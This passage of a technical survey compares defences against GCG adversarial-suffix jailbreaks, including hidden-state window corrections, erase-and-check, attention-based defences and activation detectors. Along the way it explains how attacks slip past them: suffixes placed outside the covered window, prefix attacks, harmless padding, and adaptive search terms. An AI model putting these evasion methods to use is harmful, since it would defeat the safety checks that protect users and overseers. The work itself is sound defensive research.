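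### The same window with a worse repair

The main results table for this classifier lists 33% instead of 26%. Both figures come from a twenty-position window. Training computed its perturbations on the complete model for the 26% figure, and on a pruned copy for the 33% figure. The pruned copy lacks a quarter of the MLP neurons and takes less compute. The seven-point difference is about one standard error, so pruning may not have worsened the result.

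Heavier pruning made the defence fail on most reviews. GCG succeeded on 89% of them when half the copy's neurons were removed, and on 95% when three quarters were removed. It also succeeded on 95% when a quarter of the neurons were removed at random instead of by least importance. The correction covered the same twenty positions in all these runs, but it had been trained on perturbations that did little harm to the full model, so covering every altered position achieves almost nothing if ε is large.

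The rank experiment on Llama-3.1-8B supports the same conclusion. With the same window, GCG's success rate fell from 94% at rank 4 to 15% at rank 64.

The table gives GCG's success rate against the window correction, latent adversarial training of all the weights, and R2D2, which trains on text from actual GCG attacks.

| Classifier | No defence | R2D2 | Full latent training | Window correction |
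|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 97% | 58% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, film reviews | 99% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 97% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Pythia-1.4B, spam | 96% | 11% | 29% | 8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, PasswordMatch | 92% | 4% | 88% | 52% |

Full latent training outperforms the window correction on all three film-review classifiers, by about three standard errors each. Both methods were trained on perturbations to the same final twenty positions, so full training probably does better because it can adjust every weight in every layer, whereas the window correction adjusts far fewer numbers, at one layer.

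The window correction nevertheless did better than full latent training on spam and PasswordMatch. Tuning may be part of the reason, since He and colleagues describe searching for the best layer and perturbation size for full latent training on film reviews, but not on the other two tasks. Pruning also helped on spam, where the window correction allowed 26% of attacks when the complete model generated the training perturbations and 8% when the pruned copy did. He and colleagues suggest that pruning removed noisy neurons and left a cleaner direction for the attack.

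### Attacks that begin before the window

In the tests so far, the twenty-position window contained all ten adversarial tokens and the last ten tokens of the original text. He and colleagues also ran GCG with the adversarial tokens placed 90% of the way through the review (an infix attack) and at its start (a prefix attack).

| Place of the adversarial tokens | No defence | Twenty-position window |
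|---|---|---|
| End | 97% | 26% |
| Nine tenths of the way through | 58% | 34% |
| Start | 26% | 24% |

Theorem 2 doesn't apply to most of the infix attacks. The window covers all the altered positions only if the review has at most 100 tokens, which was the minimum length in the dataset. In reviews of 200 tokens or more, the window contains no adversarial tokens, and in a 300-token review it covers only half of the 40 altered positions.

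Infix success still fell by 24 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, so partial coverage seems to be worth something. The proof of Theorem 2 adapts to this case. Each altered position outside the window, displaced by Δ_t, adds at most

(α_{T,t} B_V + M_V L_α B_K) ‖Δ_t‖

to the limit on the change at T. The limit therefore rises with the amount of disturbance that the window misses, and a window that misses a little may still protect the label. He and colleagues offer a similar explanation: the classifier reads its result from T, so correcting the positions near T removes some of what earlier text has passed on to them.

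Another possibility is that training made the classifier harder to mislead in general, by changing how the states near the end of the review influence the label. Repeating the infix attack against the one-position correction would give some idea of how much the other 19 positions contribute.

The prefix result shows no benefit. The fall from 26% to 24% is a third of a standard error, and the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point improvement to a 10-point worsening. An attack at the start of a 300-token review alters all 310 positions, and the window covers 20 of them.

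Lack of coverage is the obvious explanation for why a defence fails against text outside its window, but it may not be the only one. Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers on GCG suffixes by updating all the weights, so no window limited where the defence could act. The larger classifiers also became more robust to infix attacks, but no size became reliably robust to prefix attacks. Training against attacks in one location can therefore fail to transfer to another, even if the defence reaches every position. To separate lack of coverage from failure to transfer, one could extend the window to the whole review and also perturb the whole review during training.

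The end of the review was by far the best place for an attack without the defence, but the infix attack had the highest success rate once the defence was added. Its eight-point lead over the suffix attack could be chance. An attacker who can choose the location should therefore expect to succeed on about a third of reviews, and one who tries all three locations on each review should do at least as well.

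### Where the window must begin in a chat prompt

In a chat model, the window has to include the template tokens as well as the suffix. With Gemma2-2B's five template tokens, a 20-token window would cover only the last 15 tokens of a suffix. If the suffix had 20 tokens, a common length for GCG attacks on chat models, the first five would be outside the window.

The same counting problem can arise in classifiers. Howe and colleagues place the adversarial suffix before a fixed "Answer:" cue, so the last positions contain the developer's text. A window covering only the final position would therefore contain no adversarial tokens.

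No fixed window length is safe against an attacker who can put adversarial text at the start of the request, as the prefix attacks on chat models did. But the developer knows where the user's text begins, and the attacker cannot change any token before that point, so a window from the first token of the user's text to T always satisfies the coverage condition.

The repair is then the difficult part, because the correction would act on every word of every ordinary request, where it can do damage, and would have to fix altered states in all kinds of text instead of only in the last few tokens. He and colleagues suggest choosing the covered positions separately for each input. That would limit the damage, but an attacker could then try to manipulate the selection.

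### Added tokens have no clean state

Theorem 2 compares each repaired state with its clean version, but appended tokens have no clean version. If the comparison uses harmless filler instead, the guarantee is only as good as the model's behaviour on that filler.

Training adds no tokens, so this problem doesn't arise for the correction until a real attack. In a film review the mismatch may be fairly harmless. The final twenty positions of a training review are ordinary prose, and sentiment is usually spread over hundreds of earlier words, so the classifier can lose the content of its last ten positions and still have plenty of text to judge from.

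PasswordMatch is harder to defend with a window. Its prompts are so short that, during training, the window of twenty covers the whole input, including both passwords. During the attack, the last ten positions hold gibberish and T has to get the result of the password comparison from text further back, a situation unlike anything in training.

GCG succeeded on 52% of inputs with the window correction and on 88% with full latent training. He et al. conclude that training on hidden states transfers poorly when the suffix is about as long as the prompt. The window was twice as long as the suffix and reached back past its first token, so incomplete coverage of the suffix can't be the problem.

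R2D2 brought the rate down to 4%, so the classifier can learn to ignore text after the second password. A natural remedy would be to append filler tokens to the training inputs and perturb the states at those positions, which would give the correction a target for text that the original prompt lacks. He and colleagues didn't try this, so the missing clean state is a plausible but unproven cause of the weak result.

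### How hard the attacker tried

GCG ran for ten rounds, each replacing one token of a ten-token suffix, so each token changed once on average. Howe and colleagues chose ten rounds for undefended classifiers to keep the success rates from all being near 0% or 100%, and used many more rounds against adversarially trained classifiers.

Two results suggest that GCG's ten-round search missed many suffixes that would have worked. On the defended Qwen classifier, random suffixes succeeded on 38% of reviews and GCG on 26%. On PasswordMatch with the window correction, both succeeded on 52%. The random attack tested at most 500 suffixes per input, while GCG evaluated 1,280 candidates.

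He and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to a bias in the classifier that random suffixes could use to push negative reviews towards a positive label, and that GCG didn't fully exploit. Whatever the cause, guided search should beat random draws when its gradients are informative. When it doesn't, the defence may have made the gradients misleading without removing the weakness, so a low success rate for GCG is poor evidence of robustness. The 12-point gap on Qwen is a little under two standard errors, so the test should be repeated with more examples before anyone relies much on the result.

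None of these tests deliberately placed adversarial text just outside the window. An attacker who can only append text could write ten adversarial tokens followed by twenty words of harmless filler. The window would then contain only the filler, and T could attend directly to the uncorrected adversarial tokens. The infix attacks come close to this arrangement, but their location was fixed in advance.

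### Erasing the suffix instead of repairing it

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different defence, erase-and-check, which does not use hidden states. A separate safety filter checks the complete prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

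Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it. This guarantee holds regardless of which tokens the attacker chooses, how they search for them, or how much computing power they have.

The procedure removes the added positions, so unlike Theorem 2, it requires neither a measurement of ε nor a clean state at those positions.

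The share of harmful prompts that the procedure is certain to catch equals the share that the filter catches when there is no attack. That share was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, on 520 prompts, and 100% with DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, on 120 prompts. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%. Without the erasing step, twelve adversarial tokens were enough to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

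Like the window, the procedure depends on a length chosen in advance. A suffix of d + 1 tokens escapes the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues extend the method to text inserted elsewhere by erasing more combinations of tokens, but the cost rises steeply. These are the numbers of shortened versions to check for an input of 40 tokens:

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 20 |
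| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 610 |
| Up to 6 tokens, scattered | about 4.6 million |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, protecting against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Correcting a whole prompt's hidden states takes far less computation, since it needs one run of the model, but it has no comparable guarantee.

One faster version of the defence checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, even though its sample includes the exact original request only 30% of the time. Removing part of the suffix, or the suffix and a few words of the request, must therefore have been enough in most cases. This version has no guarantee, because an attacker could search for a suffix that still works when shortened.

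Erase-and-check can't simply replace the window in a film-review classifier. It flags a prompt if any version looks harmful, which makes sense when attackers only want harmful text to pass as safe. With film reviews, an attacker might want to change the label in either direction, and deleting a review's last twenty words can change its real sentiment. Even for harmful prompts, the guarantee covers only the filter's verdict, and it doesn't extend to requests that the filter misses without any attack.

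A certificate against adversarial suffixes must hold for every suffix length up to its limit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a defence that always deletes the last two tokens, which removes every two-token suffix but fails against one-token suffixes. Erase-and-check meets the requirement because it tries every length. The tests of the window correction used only ten-token suffixes, so its behaviour at other lengths is unknown, even for suffixes that fit inside the window.

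Both defences also assume that the attack consists of tokens added to an otherwise intact input. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check and five other defences on six open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts written in fluent language, such as role-play and fictional scenarios. The success rate was the same at every erase length. In such prompts, the harmful request is part of the story, so deleting the last words doesn't uncover a plain version for the filter to recognise. A window of hidden states would have the same problem, because even if it covered the whole prompt, the correction would have no clean original to restore.

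## Defending a model while it writes its reply

A typical chat reply is hundreds of tokens long, and the model predicts each token from the last position in the text so far. A correction made once at T, the final token of the prompt, therefore directly affects only the prediction of the reply's first token.

### What the model stores

Before it writes anything, a chat model runs the whole prompt through its layers and stores the keys and values of every position at every layer in the key-value cache. For each later token, the model computes hidden states only at the newest position, where attention uses the cached keys and values of all earlier positions. The model never recomputes those entries, so any information in them from the adversarial text stays available for the whole reply.

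Suppose a defence restores T exactly after layer 8 of a 32-layer chat model and does nothing else. T's stored entries for layer 9 are then clean, because the model computes them from the restored state. Its entries for layers 1 to 8 still come from unrepaired states. Its entries for layers 10 and above can contain influence that T has picked up again after the repair. The suffix and the other template tokens keep their altered entries at every layer.

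T attends to the suffix again in layers 9 to 32, and the model picks the first reply token from T's final state. That token might be "I", which could begin either "I cannot" or "I can help".

That word is now at position T + 1. Its input vector is clean, but nothing corrects its hidden states, and it can attend to the suffix and the altered template tokens in all 32 layers. The model chooses between "can" and "cannot" at this position, which is therefore less protected than T was.

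The model predicts the third token from position T + 2, which can attend to all the same entries and also to those of T + 1. By now, the T + 1 entries contain some of the attack's influence. The words chosen so far also affect the prediction. If the second token was "cannot", the text of the reply makes a refusal more likely, though the altered entries may still have the opposite effect.

Restoring every altered prompt position at one layer makes a classifier's output safe, but in a chat model it guarantees only that the first reply token is safe. When the model processes that token at position T + 1, it still attends to stored prompt entries from layers below the correction, which the defence did not change. The table assumes exact repairs after layer 8 and shows the layers in which altered prompt entries can still affect each reading.

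| Positions corrected | First reply token | Second reply token |
|---|---|---|
| T only | Layers 9–32 | Layers 1–32 |
| T and each new position | Layers 9–32 | Layers 9–32 |
| Every altered prompt position | None | Layers 1–8 |
| Every altered prompt position and each new position | None | None |

Only the last option fully protects the whole reply. The third row also shows why chat models should be corrected early, because the same defence applied after layer 24 would leave 24 layers of altered entries that the model could use when writing its reply.

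### Editing the stored entries

A defence could also change the stored keys and values directly. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, did this to make small models reason step by step. They ran each model on pairs of prompts, one with worked reasoning in its examples and one with bare answers, and averaged the differences between the keys and values at the last position. Then, for a new prompt, they added these averages to the stored entries of one position, once, at every layer:

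K → K + c_K S_K

V → V + c_V S_V

S_K and S_V are the average differences for that layer, and c_K and c_V set the strength. The model then writes its reply as usual.

Steering methods normally change the current hidden state instead, and repeat the change for every new token. Each change passes through the later layers and partly into the stored entries, where it affects later tokens that also receive the same change directly. Belitsky and colleagues say these effects can build up, making steering very sensitive to its strength setting. An edit to stored entries doesn't compound this way, because the model never processes those entries again. A defence that restores clean values should also cause less build-up than one that adds a fixed change, since an accurate repair leaves an already clean state alone.

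After the edit to a single position, Llama-3.1-8B's replies grew from an average of 156 tokens to 297 across four reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.6% on one set of science questions but fell slightly on a set of arithmetic problems. None of these tests involved an attack, but they show that the stored entries of one position can shape a reply hundreds of tokens long. There is no obvious reason why the effects of entries altered by an attacker would fade any faster.

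Editing the cached keys and values at T cannot on its own change the first reply token, because the model picks that token from T's final hidden state, which has already been computed by the time the entries are in the cache. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline, so that the first reply token comes from a position that attends to the edited entries. Correcting the hidden state at T affects the first reply token immediately but leaves T's stored entries at the lower layers unchanged.

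A cache edit could in principle repair the altered entries at all layers, including the lower ones that a one-layer correction misses. This would require the clean entries at every layer, for the template tokens as well as the suffix. Deleting the suffix's entries after the model has processed the prompt would probably do little against GCG, because the suffix has already influenced the template tokens' entries. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix almost always stopped the attack, while blocking it from the affirmative opening of the reply only occasionally did.

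### Weakening what the template tokens receive

That result suggests defending the template tokens while the model processes the prompt. Ben-Tov and colleagues built such a defence, called Hijacking Suppression. It needs no training and has no step for locating the suffix.

The defence uses attention weight to rank every contribution that a user token makes to a template token's attention update, counting each head and layer separately. It then multiplies the top 1% of contributions by 0.1. Gemma2-2B has 26 layers of eight heads and five template tokens, so a 40-token user message produces 41,600 contributions, and the defence weakens 416 of them.

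In the strong attack on the four-position example, the two altered positions have the largest weights and contribute 0.35 each to the output at T. Multiplying both contributions by 0.1 changes the output from 0.5 to −0.13. The sign is right again, but the output is still far from its clean value of −0.4 because the defence doesn't restore the weight position 1 lost.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence on 1,500 GCG prompts per model. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge preferred the model's replies to an older model's on 805 harmless instructions. MMLU measures accuracy on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

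| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the prompts so that 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline, so the starting rate of 60% doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are. The useful figure is the relative drop, which ranges from about 61% on Llama to 84% on Gemma.

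All six utility scores fell, so the rule probably does reduce utility, though only slightly. It always weakens 1% of the contributions, even on a harmless prompt, where the strongest contributions carry the user's request.

The defence limits how much the template tokens take in from the suffix positions, so it works even though those positions keep their altered states. Because it acts at every layer and on all the template tokens, it approximates the second complete method, controlling everything T receives. Its effect also lasts through the reply, because the keys and values the template tokens leave behind carry less of the suffix's influence at every layer, which a correction at one layer can't achieve. Reply tokens can still attend to the suffix directly, but for ordinary GCG suffixes that route seems to matter much less.

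The defence might matter more against an attacker who knows about it. Ben-Tov and colleagues don't report testing this; they tested the defence on suffixes optimised on undefended models. Their work on strengthening GCG suggests that attackers could adapt. They added a term to the search that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix. This raised the average share of harmful requests that a suffix unlocked from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B.

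GCG can therefore shape where attention goes while it searches for a suffix that works. A different loss term might spread the suffix's influence over many moderate contributions, so that fewer fall in the top 1%, or reward attention from the reply tokens instead. Either kind of suffix might be weaker than an ordinary one, but the published tests don't show whether it would be. A prefix attack might also partly evade the defense, because some of its influence reaches the template tokens through the words of the request.

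### Sharpening attention at each reply token

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) also start from the attention that a successful attack takes away from the harmful request. For each head, they add up the attention from the last prompt token to the request, then divide the total under attack by the total for the request alone. They call the result the attention rate. A rate of 0.3 means that the request gets 30% of its normal attention.

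The GCG search ran for 2,000 steps with 60-token suffixes on 100 harmful requests. On Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. Even the unoptimised suffix takes some attention, so only the drop from 0.8 reflects the search. The same pattern appeared with attacks that rewrite the whole prompt and with attacks that precede the request with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful questions.

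For those two attacks, Hu and colleagues had no record of a prompt improving step by step, so they started with the finished prompt and replaced a growing share of the text around the request with a placeholder. As they replaced more of the attack text, the attention rate rose and attack success fell. This is a correlation, since replacing the text also removes whatever content it was contributing.

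Their defence, Attention Sharpening, changes how each new token distributes its attention over the prompt. If A is the total attention that the prompt would normally receive from that token, the new weight on prompt position t is

α′_t = A · exp(s_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The scores s are the usual attention scores, and the sum runs over the prompt. A temperature τ below 1 shifts attention towards the prompt positions that already have the most, without changing the prompt's total attention.

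Sharpening helps a head only if the request still outweighs the suffix. In the milder attack on the four-position example, setting τ = 0.5 changes the weights from (0.38, 0.215, 0.215, 0.19) to about (0.53, 0.17, 0.17, 0.13), which moves the output from 0.05 to −0.19, back towards refusal. In the strong attack, the altered positions already have the largest weights, so sharpening favours them and the output rises from 0.5 to about 0.69.

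Hu and colleagues expect both cases to occur. They argue that if the attention ends up on the attack text, the model may attend too little to the request to give a harmful answer, which also defeats the attack. In the example, the attack would have to fail for that reason, because the head's refusal signal gets weaker.

They tested the defence on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts from four attack methods that had all succeeded without it. They compared it with Token Highlighter, which shrinks the input vectors of the tokens that matter most to an attack, and SmoothLLM, which randomly alters several copies of the prompt and combines the replies. The figures are averages over the four models, and usefulness is again the AlpacaEval score.

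| Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Half of the attacks still succeeded, with success rates ranging from 28% on Gemma2-9B to 75% on Mistral-7B. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures. Sharpening has the advantage of needing little computation, because it requires neither Token Highlighter's gradient computation nor SmoothLLM's 20 model runs.

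Unlike Ben-Tov and colleagues, Hu and colleagues also ran GCG against the defended models. The attack's average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at τ = 0.4 and 23% at τ = 0.2. Most of the drop came from the more vulnerable models. The rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. Lower temperatures also made replies to harmless prompts worse.

These encouraging results may overstate the protection. Sharpened attention pushes many weights close to zero or their maximum, where gradients shrink. GCG relies on gradients, so it may have missed suffixes that still work, as it seems to have done against the window correction. A search without gradients would help settle this.

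As written, the formula also applies sharpening later than Hijacking Suppression acts. It changes attention only at positions where the model is about to produce a token, starting with T. The template tokens before T still attend to the suffix at normal strength, so their stored entries keep its influence.

### Safety training concentrated on the opening words

How much a correction at T can achieve depends on how the model behaves after its first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply.

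"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base models they were trained from. The study measured how much each pair's next-token probabilities differed at every token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, each chat model's predictions were close to those of its base model, which had no safety training.

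Refusal openings alone account for much of the safe behaviour. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the harmful requests. The base model gave harmful replies to 69% of them, but to only 2% when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead started the chat models' replies with tokens from a harmful answer, attack success rose from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens.

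They trace this to the training data. People writing example replies don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. When a model learns from scores on its own replies, it soon refuses from the first word, so it rarely produces a harmful beginning that training could penalise. They instead trained models on replies that start harmfully and then refuse, which often made the models more robust to attacks on the opening.

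This partly helps a correction made only once, at T. If the correction produces a refusal in the first token or two, the rest of the reply will usually follow, even though the stored entries are still altered. But one token may not be enough. If the first token is "I", the reply could still become a refusal or a compliant answer, and the model chooses the words that decide this at T + 1 and T + 2, which the correction doesn't cover. If those words begin to comply, a shallowly trained model has little left to stop it from continuing.

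The opening of a reply doesn't fully determine whether an attack succeeds, though. Some of the failed GCG attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues collected produced replies that began by agreeing and then refused. And when they copied attention outputs from successful attacks into failed ones, copying at both the template tokens and the first few reply tokens made slightly more of the failed attacks succeed than copying at the template tokens alone. The positions just after T evidently also contribute to an attack's success.

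Several defences protect more than the first token of the reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes SafeDecoding, which guards the first two tokens, and MOGU, which guards the first five. Either would cover the choice between "I can" and "I cannot", but neither would guard the tenth token, where a reply could still turn harmful.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early in the reply, but it replaces the refusal opening with an assessment. The assessment ends in an explicit decision that controls the rest of the reply. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the effect faded afterward. This spreads the protection over more tokens than a short refusal does. However, the assessment tokens can still attend to the suffix, so an attacker could search for text that leads to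 the wrong decision.

### Acting throughout the reply

A defense can instead intervene throughout the reply. Once its detector has fired, Bosco and Srinivasan's selective gate adds its refusal vectors at every reply token. Attention Sharpening changes how each new token attends to the prompt.

Steering a model at every step can slow it down. Belitsky and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per token with this method, compared with 10 when they left the model unmodified or edited the stored entries once. Adding a vector takes very little arithmetic, so most of the delay probably comes from software that interrupts the model at each step. A better implementation might avoid this delay.

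*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the template tokens that normally introduce the model's turn and inserts them again in the middle of a reply. The hidden states at these tokens separate harmful from harmless replies more clearly than the state at the last ordinary token, and the separation improves as the reply gets longer. Harmful text that the model has already written seems to make the attack easier to recognise, but a correction at T can't use that text.

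To defend the whole reply, a low-rank correction like the one He and colleagues trained would have to be applied at each new position as well as in the prompt. Computation at each corrected position would then continue from a repaired state at the chosen layer. If the correction covered only T and the new positions, each of them could still pick up adversarial influence from the altered prompt positions in the layers above. If it also covered the altered positions, an exact repair would block this influence throughout the reply. An inexact repair would leave small errors at many positions, all of which would feed into the computation of later tokens.

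He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their success rates don't measure how well the correction works in a model that writes text. They expect the savings in computation to carry over to such models, because neither the simulated attack nor the update to the correction depends on the two-class head. They leave testing the gains in robustness on generative models and against jailbreak attacks to future work. Those tests would have to specify whether the correction also acts on the reply, since the window they studied ends at T.

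## Detectors that read one position or many

A detector reads hidden states to judge whether the input looks harmful, without changing them. If it flags the input, the system can refuse to answer, so whatever T would have picked up in later layers no longer matters. A detector fails when the evidence of harm is weak at the positions it reads, even if it is strong elsewhere in the prompt. Attention undermines a correction at T, but it helps a detector there because it also brings T evidence that the prompt is harmful.

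### Reading the last token

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a detector that reads only the final token before the reply, but reads it at every layer. For each layer l, they used labelled prompts to find the direction v_l that best separates harmful from harmless ones. The detector then measures how closely the hidden state points along it:

p_l = h(T, l) · v_l / (‖h(T, l)‖ ‖v_l‖)

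p_l tends to rise steadily from layer to layer for harmful prompts but stays near zero for harmless ones. A tiny classifier classifies the prompt using seven features of the sequence of p_l values, such as the final value and the layer at which p_l first becomes high.

They also tried reading other positions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100.

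| Position read | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Average over all tokens | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| Last token | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The last token did best on all three models. Mohammad and Bayazıt explain that averaging across tokens dilutes the last token's summary of the prompt with tokens that serve other functions.

The first-token score is suspiciously high, because a first token can't attend to anything after it. If that token is the fixed start marker, its hidden states are the same for every prompt and can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it is the user's first word, the detector judged each prompt from that word alone. Either the opening words in these benchmarks often reveal the label, or something is wrong with the measurement. Random directions also scored 77.2 on Llama, so the learned directions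 add only about nine points. The 2.2-point gap between the average and the last token is about a quarter of that gain.

The comparison may also favour the last token, because the description suggests that the directions came from last-token states in every case, and such directions can work badly at other positions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token of three models, then scored each text by its highest-scoring token instead of its last. Detection got worse in all six cases. The paper notes that directions fitted on all the tokens might have done better, but it didn't test any. A developer who wants to read more positions should therefore retrain the detector for them. Similarly, a correction trained at T may not suit earlier positions.

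The best choice also varies with the subject. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental themes in text, and taking the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance themes.

### Harmless text after the harmful request

An attacker can try to weaken the evidence at the last token by adding harmless text after the request. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by appending up to 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts. They compared their usual detector with a simpler one that uses only the largest p_l across all layers.

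| Harmless tokens added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual detector | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| Largest value over layers | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 83.8 |

The simpler detector scores 0.4 points lower than the other without padding, but its score drops less than half as much with 200 tokens of padding. The paper calls it max-pooling, which often means taking a maximum over tokens, but both detectors in this test read only the last token. The test therefore shows that combining layers differently helps against padding, but it doesn't measure how much reading more positions would help.

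Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so appended text can't change the hidden states of the original request or the scores a detector gives them. A detector that scores every token and takes the maximum will therefore still flag a request if one of its tokens was already above the threshold, whether harmless filler or an optimised suffix follows it. Averaging the scores doesn't give this protection, because each harmless token lowers the average.

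The guarantee covers only text that follows the request. A prefix changes the hidden states of every token after it, so it could lower the request's scores, and an attacker can also reword the request. The guarantee also requires the request's own tokens to score above the threshold. If the evidence becomes clear only at the template tokens, a suffix can still weaken it there.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

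In a chat model, "the last token" can mean the last token the user wrote or the last template token, which is at T. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared these two positions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

They first averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted, separately for each layer and position. A new hidden state h then gets the score

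s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, accepted harmless average)

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests.

On ordinary requests, this score can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because the two occur together. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the user's text, the accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to other harmful requests. At T, they were closer to the accepted harmless requests. The refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern at both positions. Hidden states at the end of the user's text thus seem to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, and those at T mainly whether the model will refuse.

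A second experiment tested whether this difference has a causal role. The prompt described a user's request and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". When the team pushed the hidden states along the direction found at the end of the user's text, the model began to answer "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful. Pushing along the direction from T generally left the answer at "No", which is a kind of refusal.

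Without the template tokens, the models also refused fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 96% to 59% on Llama-3-8B and by 15 to 17 percentage points on the other two models.

These results suggest that a detector relying on the refusal signal at T becomes less reliable when an attack works, because a successful suffix suppresses that signal. The end of the user's text may still show that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads this position and averages its score over all layers. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text, on attacks that had succeeded. Each cell gives the share of these attacks that Latent Guard caught, followed by the share that Llama Guard 3 caught.

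| Model | GCG suffix | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak script around the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% / 100% | 42% / 0% | 100% / 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91% / 99% | 65% / 7% | 100% / 50% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% / 98% | 75% / 18% | 54% / 91% |

Persuasive rewording was the hardest attack for Latent Guard to detect on two of the three models. In some of these cases, the hidden states at the end of the user's text also looked harmless, so reading that position instead of T wouldn't have revealed the attack.

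The comparison is with an outside classifier instead of the same detector at T, so it doesn't isolate the effect of position. T also seems to retain some information about harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector scored 95.8 with Llama on a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, and 93.1 on a subset chosen to differ from the training data. They trained it to predict harmfulness, so it could use any traces of harm left at T in addition to the refusal signal.

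The end of the user's text is not a safe place to read either. In a suffix attack, the attacker chooses the token at that position because it is the last token of the suffix. The GCG suffixes in this test were optimized only to make the model comply, and a suffix also optimized to look harmless at that position might evade Latent Guard. Harmless filler after the request would also move the reading position, so the padding problem remains.

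### Designs that read every position

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's detectors for cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detectors had to work on very long prompts, and they read every position at one layer in the middle of the model. Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector instead reads one position at every layer.

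The baseline detector gives each position a score and averages the scores. The other designs first pass each hidden state through a small network, whose output at position j is y_j. A learned vector v turns that output into a score for harm, and another learned vector q turns it into a weight:

e_j = v · y_j

w_j = exp(q · y_j)

These weights belong to the detector and are separate from the model's own attention. The designs differ in how they combine the scores.

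- An attention-weighted average is Σ w_j e_j / Σ w_j over the whole prompt, so the tokens that the detector considers important count more.
- The highest-scoring-token design, called MultiMax, uses max e_j and ignores every other token.
- The sliding-window design computes the attention-weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the largest of these averages.

The first two run several copies of this calculation with different learned vectors and add up the results.

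For an example with one copy, suppose an alarm sounds when the total is above 0. Each ordinary token has a score of −1 and a weight of 1. The prompt also contains a harmful stretch of ten tokens, each with a score of 5 and a weight of 55.

| Prompt length | Plain average | Attention-weighted average | Highest token | Best ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.40 | 4.16 | 5 | 5 |
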